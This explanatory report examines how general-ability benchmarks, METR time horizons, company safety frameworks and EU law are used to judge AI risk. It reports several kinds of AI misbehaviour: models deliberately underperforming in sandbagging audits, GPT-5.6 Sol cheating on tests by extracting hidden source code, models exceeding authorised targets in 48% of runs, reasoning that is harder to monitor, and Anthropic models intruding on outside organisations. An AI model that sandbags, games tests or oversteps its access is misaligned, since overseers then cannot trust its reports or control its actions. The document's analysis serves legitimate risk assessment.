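Studies of detecting hidden abilities have had mixed results. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Further training on a few good examples was often enough to fully restore the ability.

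In AISI's *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed, and another team tried to identify which ones. The second team couldn't do so reliably from either the models' answers or their internal workings. Prompts didn't reliably bring out the hidden ability either. Training on a single correct demonstration of the task always did, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything.

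That last problem is less serious when the goal is to judge a threat. A tester who wants to know whether a system can attack a power grid needs to find the ability, and it hardly matters whether the system was hiding it or just needed practice. A bigger problem is that this method needs a correct demonstration. Testers may not have one for a task that no person has managed, and may not want to produce one for building a weapon. Researchers also planted the hidden abilities in both studies, and a model that learned to hide an ability by itself might respond differently.

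### A test can run out of hard tasks

A score can also be a poor limit because the test has a ceiling. The best-known example is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the people timed are professionals with about five years' experience on average, not typical adults. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean the model works for two hours, since models are often several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

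METR fits a curve to each model's results. Its published formula is equivalent to

P(success on a task of length t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 16 hours and β is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of four-hour tasks, 33% of 32-hour tasks and 9% of 160-hour tasks. The horizon is the middle of a slope, and a system will sometimes complete tasks far beyond it.

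METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts would therefore help mainly with the last group.

To find h, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes. Suppose a test's ten longest tasks each take a person 16 hours, and β is fixed at 1. An estimate of h from those ten tasks alone depends on how many of them the model completes.

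| 16-hour tasks completed | Estimated 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 16 hours |
| 7 of 10 | 37 hours |
| 8 of 10 | 64 hours |
| 9 of 10 | 144 hours |
| 10 of 10 | No upper limit |

Near the top of a test's range, one lucky run or one faulty task can more than double the estimate. This began to affect METR's estimates in early 2026. In January, METR acknowledged that its expanded set had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a range of 5 to 66 hours. Choices in the analysis also matter more near the top. When METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake in March, recent estimates fell by up to 20%. METR now marks any value above 16 hours as unreliable with that set of tasks.

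The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that people make too much of this, because the tasks run out only if 50% success is enough, and plenty of room remains at 80% or 95%. He is right about reliability, since Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was only about four hours. But someone judging a threat needs a different part of the curve from a company choosing a programmer. An attacker who can try 30 times without being caught may be satisfied with 10% success, and the 10% horizon lies beyond the longest tasks in the test.

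### Three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's June 2026 estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol varied more than twentyfold depending on how METR treated cheating. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one case GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. It cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness.

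| How METR counts the cheating runs | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of the three ways of scoring runs in which a model cheated a robust measurement. Counting them as failures assumes the model couldn't have done the work without cheating, which we don't know. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do, although the ability to break into a scoring system matters for security in itself.

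METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models at software and research, and that it would not allow fully automated AI research. It based this on other test scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend. These are reasonable grounds, but METR was no longer relying on its own measurement. OpenAI also had the right to approve the report, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

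METR released harder tasks in November, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review. Models kept improving exponentially on some tasks but were weaker on work that needed judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

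With these results, METR again has failures to measure, but perhaps not for long. Models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar" at designing tests, while newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar".

### Inability arguments

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes one basic form as the inability argument, in which the system is safe because it could not do the harm in question even if it tried. The argument is attractive because it applies whatever the system is inclined to do and whoever gets hold of it.

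METR came close to treating a low score as a limit when it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It considered whether the model would automate AI research, or copy itself and survive without permission. It judged the risk low partly because the model's time horizon was about 2 hours 42 minutes, and probably no more than 5 hours 50 minutes. Either threat would presumably require much longer work. METR also relied on the absence of important changes to the model's design, its access to tools or the incentives in its training. The incentives matter because new ones could give a model a reason to hide what it can do.

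An argument that a system is too weak to cause a harm needs to start with a threat model that identifies a step the harm requires. If a gang needs an AI model to find a new flaw in hospital software, testers can ask the model to find flaws in similar software with no defenders watching. Failure is evidence that the model couldn't do the real job, which is harder than the test. The testers also need to draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the gang could, check whether it is deliberately underperforming, leave a safety margin and say when they will repeat the test.

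Witkin's *Against the METR graph* criticizes METR's tasks as unrealistic because they rarely punish mistakes and never require a model to deal with other agents. If that makes the tasks easier than real work, the criticism is a reason to put more trust in a low score as a limit on what a model can do, even though it weakens a high score as evidence of ability.

A general-ability score provides little of the evidence this argument needs. Solving a grid game isn't a step in breaking into a hospital, and a total score can hide the one ability that the harm requires. General-ability tests also aren't always designed to draw out a system's best performance. ARC Prize's minimal harness is suited to comparing systems fairly, not to finding the limit of what they can do. A low total could rule out a particular harm only if Jilk's necessity claim were true for that harm, and that claim is what someone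 would be trying to establish.

### When failure is good evidence

Repeated failure lowers the probability that a system has an ability. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a tester initially gives a system a 50% chance of having the ability, and that a system with it would succeed in a fifth of its attempts. After 20 failures, the probability falls to about 1%. Scepticism about low scores goes too far if it ignores this evidence, because every system would then be presumed dangerous and no test could show otherwise.

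That assumes the set-up gives the system a fair chance. If there is a 10% chance that something in it, such as a missing tool, would block even a capable system, 20 failures leave the probability that the system is capable at about 10%, and no number of further runs can bring it below 9%. Varying the set-up lowers it much further. With three set-ups, each with its own separate 10% chance of being faulty, 20 failures on each bring the probability down to about 0.1%. Many failures across varied set-ups are therefore strong evidence that the system lacks the ability, provided that the set-ups don't all go wrong for the same reason. Sandbagging is the most obvious shared reason, because it comes from the model and would carry over from one set-up to the next.

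Failures at real work are especially good evidence of a model's limits, since the people using it want it to succeed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. The company's researchers know the models well and spend a median of $2,400 a day each on them at list prices, so it's hard to believe that a much better prompt would have prevented most of these failures.

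In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's tests imply lengths 33 and 41 times greater. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and someone who knows it well can be much faster. Naam also had to adjust the OpenAI figure for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faulty tools, which cause failures without showing any lack of ability. Even so, a gap that large is a good reason to doubt that leading models can already do weeks of unsupervised research.

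A low score is a weaker reason to expect that agents won't be able to do the tasks next year. In March, OpenAI's agents completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks and 13% of the longer ones. Seven months later, the first rate had doubled and the second had nearly tripled.

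## How do developers and governments use general-ability scores when they judge risk?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a framework for deciding who may use a new model, for what, and with which safeguards. The thresholds in these frameworks concern particular harms and the automation of AI research, and none is set at general human-level ability. The companies use general-ability scores only as supporting evidence.

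### Thresholds in the company frameworks

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a capability has to meet five criteria before OpenAI treats it as relevant to risk. One criterion is a plausible route to severe harm, so OpenAI needs a threat model before it can set a threshold. General intelligence doesn't qualify by itself because it doesn't lead to any particular harm.

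Each area has two levels. A model at the High level needs safeguards before OpenAI releases it, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. Scores on tests of a single area have shaped OpenAI's preparations. In a capture-the-flag exercise, where players break into prepared computer systems, GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI was planning by then as though each new model could reach the High level in cybersecurity.

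Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has four thresholds:

- **Known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1).** The model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use them.
- **New chemical or biological weapons (CB-2).** The model can stand in for the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.
- **Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings.** People rely heavily on the system and give it access to sensitive assets, and it has at least a moderate ability to act by itself and hide what it does.
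- **Automated research.** The model can replace large, top-tier research teams or dramatically speed up their work. For now, Anthropic checks this only for AI research.

This list has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, although Anthropic tests for them and restricts its models accordingly. The misalignment threshold depends partly on a system's surroundings, so a company could cross it by giving an existing model more access.

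Anthropic will consider the research threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. This is the closest its policy comes to a test of human-level ability, but it compares models with specialists doing their actual jobs, so a system could far outperform Jilk's typical human and still not meet the threshold.

Crossing a threshold doesn't necessarily stop development. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. The current version separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following unilaterally. It does promise to delay development when it has a highly capable model, a clear lead over competitors and no strong argument that the risk is contained.

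The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, that cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. It also describes a more exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control.

### What led OpenAI to restrict Astra

In the first week of September 2026, ARC Prize reported that GPT-6 Astra had matched people's efficiency on ARC-AGI-3. That same week, Astra became OpenAI's first model at the Critical cyber level. The restrictions on Astra were a response to the cyber evidence and began almost a month before ARC Prize published its result.

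OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, explains that internal tests of coding and cybersecurity, along with experts' assessments, had left the company unable to rule out the Critical level. A model reaches that level if it can do either of two things:

- find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, without human help
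- invent and carry out a complete new attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal

OpenAI's 2025 framework didn't yet specify what should happen at the Critical level, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. In August 2026, OpenAI tightened security around Astra, paused internal work that didn't meet the new standard, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited the attack on Hugging Face and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for stronger safeguards at every stage of training. Astra had no part in that attack, so the first reason was based on the behaviour of other models. The company also paused some of its training for two weeks.

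OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports results from ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which test whether a model can write working code that takes advantage of a known software flaw. OpenAI worried that models might have seen old flaws in training, so it built another version of ExploitBench from flaws that were at most three months old. The table compares these results with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many general tests into one score.

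| Model | General index | ExploitBench | ExploitBench, recent flaws | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.9 | 78.5% | 5.5% | 30.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.2 | 100% | 39.0% | 42.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.1 | 70% | Not given | 22.0% |

Astra scored about seven times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol on the recent flaws but only 0.3 points higher on the general index. A rule that restricted every model above 62 on this version of the index would have covered Opus 5 but not Astra, although Opus 5 did worse on both exploit tests it took. Astra improved greatly on ARC-AGI-3, another general test, so a regulator relying on general ability would have reached opposite conclusions depending on which test it chose.

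These are mostly the company's own measurements, and exploiting a known flaw is only part of what the Critical level requires. The experts' findings come closer to that definition. They found that, without its safeguards, Astra could use previously unknown flaws to run code of its choice in well-defended web browsers, and could write exploits that gave it greater privileges on well-defended operating systems.

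The limits on the public version match this evidence fairly closely. Astra will review code for security problems and write repairs, but it refuses more advanced work, such as creating an exploit to prove a flaw is real. OpenAI planned to loosen these limits for defenders through a separate access programme. It also monitors the public version for unauthorised behaviour and can stop a task automatically.

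OpenAI tested Astra's propensities too. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, while Astra never did. This result is encouraging, but a test built around one incident can't show how a model behaves in other situations. OpenAI also found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, which matters because the safeguards rely partly on reading that reasoning.

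ARC Prize is considering how its next tests could measure recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones. Such a test would be more relevant than games to the companies' thresholds for AI research.

### How Anthropic uses a general index to measure pace

Anthropic uses a general-capability score to judge one kind of risk. A doubling in the pace of AI progress can also meet its research threshold if automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic defines doubling as two years' normal progress in one. If computing power and the efficiency of its use each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. A year at double the pace would bring a gain of 9 × 9, or 81 times. Doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't necessarily be enough, because twice the research effort may not produce twice the progress.

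To track this pace, the company uses the Anthropic ECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index relies on item response theory, a method from educational testing. In a common form of the method, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a sets how sharply scores rise as capability increases. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known results, which lets researchers compare models that took different tests. On the public index, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI.

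Anthropic then looks for a change in the trend. As *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, it picks an earlier model as a breakpoint, fits separate straight lines to the scores before and after it, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 2 means scores are rising twice as fast. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year once Claude Mythos Preview was included, a ratio of 1.86.

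A single jump can produce a high ratio even if the underlying pace hasn't changed. Suppose scores normally rise by 15.5 points a year, and a model released half a year after the breakpoint lands five points above the trend. A line from the breakpoint to that model's score rises by 25.5 points a year, a ratio of 1.65. If later models stay five points above the old trend, the ratio falls to 1.32 one year after the breakpoint and 1.16 after two.

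A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 puts Mythos 5.1 at 161.98 on the index, which is above the old trend by about the same margin as other recent models of its class. Anthropic therefore thinks Mythos Preview was roughly a one-time jump rather than the start of faster progress.

The index is too imprecise for one new model to show whether the trend has changed. The 95% interval for Mythos 5.1 runs from 158.2 to 169.0, which equals about eight months of progress at the earlier rate. Some of this uncertainty probably affects all models alike and matters less for the trend. Anthropic also recalculates every score when it adds models or tests, so Opus 5's score fell from 162.1 in July to 160.73 in September.

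Even a clear doubling wouldn't show that AI had caused it, because a company might also have hired more people or bought more computers. Anthropic therefore checks internal measures of how much AI speeds up its research. It has found no sustained doubling that it can attribute to AI, but it admits that these measures lag, so they could miss a very recent change.

Outsiders can't fully check this conclusion, because much of the internal evidence is secret. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew partly on an unpublished document from Anthropic. When METR assessed Mythos 5.1, it ran only a few tests of its own and relied mainly on information from the company, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview.

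Anthropic separately judges whether a model could replace its researchers, mostly from its staff's experience of working with the model. It also uses CoBench, a test in which a model gets the company's code, records and messages from a past date and must find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic expects a model that could replace its staff to score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored less.

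Anthropic used to rely more on a set of automated research tasks. If a model failed them, the company could be confident that the model lacked the abilities needed to speed up research substantially. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that by July 2026 the model had beaten the top human level on all but two of the tasks, and that the company no longer bases its decision on them. The general index and staff judgement presumably matter more now because the tasks have become too easy.

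### Models with the same score and different risks

Opus 5 and Mythos 5 scored almost the same on Anthropic's index in July 2026, at 162.1 and 161.3. But Anthropic found that Opus 5 was substantially worse than Mythos 5 at exploiting software flaws.

The two models also differed in a small biology experiment. Anthropic asked each to plan a 24-hour, $10,000 project to design 30 proteins that would attach to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30, ranked and checked. An early version of Opus 5 produced 17 unranked designs in one of its two attempts and none in the other, because it kept getting stuck checking its own work. Three runs are weak evidence of how often this happens, but the experiment revealed a difference that shorter automated tests had missed.

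Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are a simpler example, because they are the same trained model with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 is public and blocks some biology and cybersecurity work, while Mythos 5.1 allows more of it for people Anthropic has vetted. The underlying ability is identical, but a criminal would find it much harder to use through Fable 5.1.

Anthropic judged in September that this model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It did very well on some automated tests, and using only its own knowledge, it outperformed a specialised protein model at predicting whether altered virus shells would assemble. But human experts found that it rarely proposed anything truly new and tended to return to the same design however they prompted it. It also accepted weak questions without challenge, missed how errors build up over a long project and sometimes misreported the findings of real papers. Anthropic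 considered these weaknesses serious enough that the model could not replace a rare specialist.

In the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing the recently disclosed incidents in its cybersecurity tests.

### Using general ability to decide how closely to look

Comparisons of general capability also help Anthropic decide how much to investigate a model. Its policy requires it to publish a new risk analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed. It may skip expensive work such as uplift trials for a model that doesn't advance the frontier. Anthropic treated Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities partly because the model was broadly more capable than earlier ones it had already treated that way.

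This saves effort and usually makes sense, because a model that is weaker at almost everything is unlikely to need the most expensive tests. But it can miss a model that is unremarkable overall and unusually good at one harmful task. Astra was close to that on the Artificial Analysis index, and a company that relied on that score might not have tested it further. Running cheap tests in every dangerous area, whatever the general score, would reduce this problem.

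### Laws and contracts with a general trigger

The European Union's AI Act uses general capability to identify general-purpose models "with systemic risk". These are models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the comparison is with other AI systems rather than with people. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The European Commission can also add a model trained with fewer, based on criteria that include its benchmark results, its ability to learn new tasks, its autonomy, its tools and its number of users.

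The developer of such a model must test it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. So a developer whose model meets the general trigger has to investigate specific dangers. GovAI notes that company frameworks were a foundation for the EU rules and for laws in California and New York.

A contract between OpenAI and Microsoft came closer to a test of human-level ability. Under terms the companies announced in October 2025, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Verification would end a revenue-sharing arrangement and could end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods before 2030. It would not require OpenAI to make a system safer or hold back its release. The companies can also change such terms whenever they both agree, so the public can't rely on such a contract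 for protection.

### The case for general triggers, and against them

A general trigger can apply early in a model's development. A developer knows roughly how much computing a training run will use before it starts, so a regulator can ask for safety plans before the model exists. Benchmark scores are available later, but still before anyone has run a long uplift trial. A single number is also easier to write into law and enforce than a definition like OpenAI's Critical level, because experts may disagree about which systems count as well defended.

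The best reason for such a trigger is that it doesn't require anyone to predict the danger. Anthropic didn't deliberately train Opus 5 on cybersecurity and thinks the model's skills there probably came from general improvement. Dangerous abilities could develop the same way in areas that nobody tests. Anthropic also warns that its biology tests may miss the risk from general improvements that make biological research more productive.

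Developers can get around triggers based on training computation or general-ability scores. Davidson, Denain and colleagues found in 2023 that techniques applied after training can improve results on a particular task as much as a fivefold increase in training computation would. A model trained with 4 × 10^24 operations, below the EU's threshold, might then do that task as well as one trained with 2 × 10^25, which is above it. A developer can also train a model to do well on the tests in an index, or to do badly on them if a low score would avoid regulation.

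Triggers based on general ability can also come too late for narrow dangers. GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step network attack while scoring below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. A rule triggered by human parity on that test would have taken effect only with Astra, several months later. Setting the trigger much lower would catch dangerous models sooner, but also many harmless ones. Those false alarms are acceptable if the consequence is a few weeks of testing, but harder to justify if it is a ban.

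The table sets a general-ability score beside the other evidence that an assessor needs.

| Evidence | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General-ability score | How does the system compare with people or other models across many tasks? | Astra matched people's efficiency on ARC-AGI-3 |
| Domain tests | Can it do a particular harmful task? | Astra scored 39% on exploiting recent software flaws |
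| Uplift trials | How much does it help people to do such a task? | In the 2025 biology trial, novices with AI completed the core tasks about as often as those without it |
| Propensity tests | What does it tend to do when it has the chance to overstep? | GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases in one test |
| Access and permissions | What can it reach, and what can it do without approval? | Anthropic's models had Internet access in tests that were supposed to be isolated |
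| Safeguards | Can a determined user, or the system itself, get past the restrictions? | Anthropic had found no jailbreak of critical severity for Fable 5.1 at its release |
| Incident records | What has already gone wrong, and did anyone notice in time? | Two organisations hadn't detected the intrusions by Anthropic's models before the company told them |
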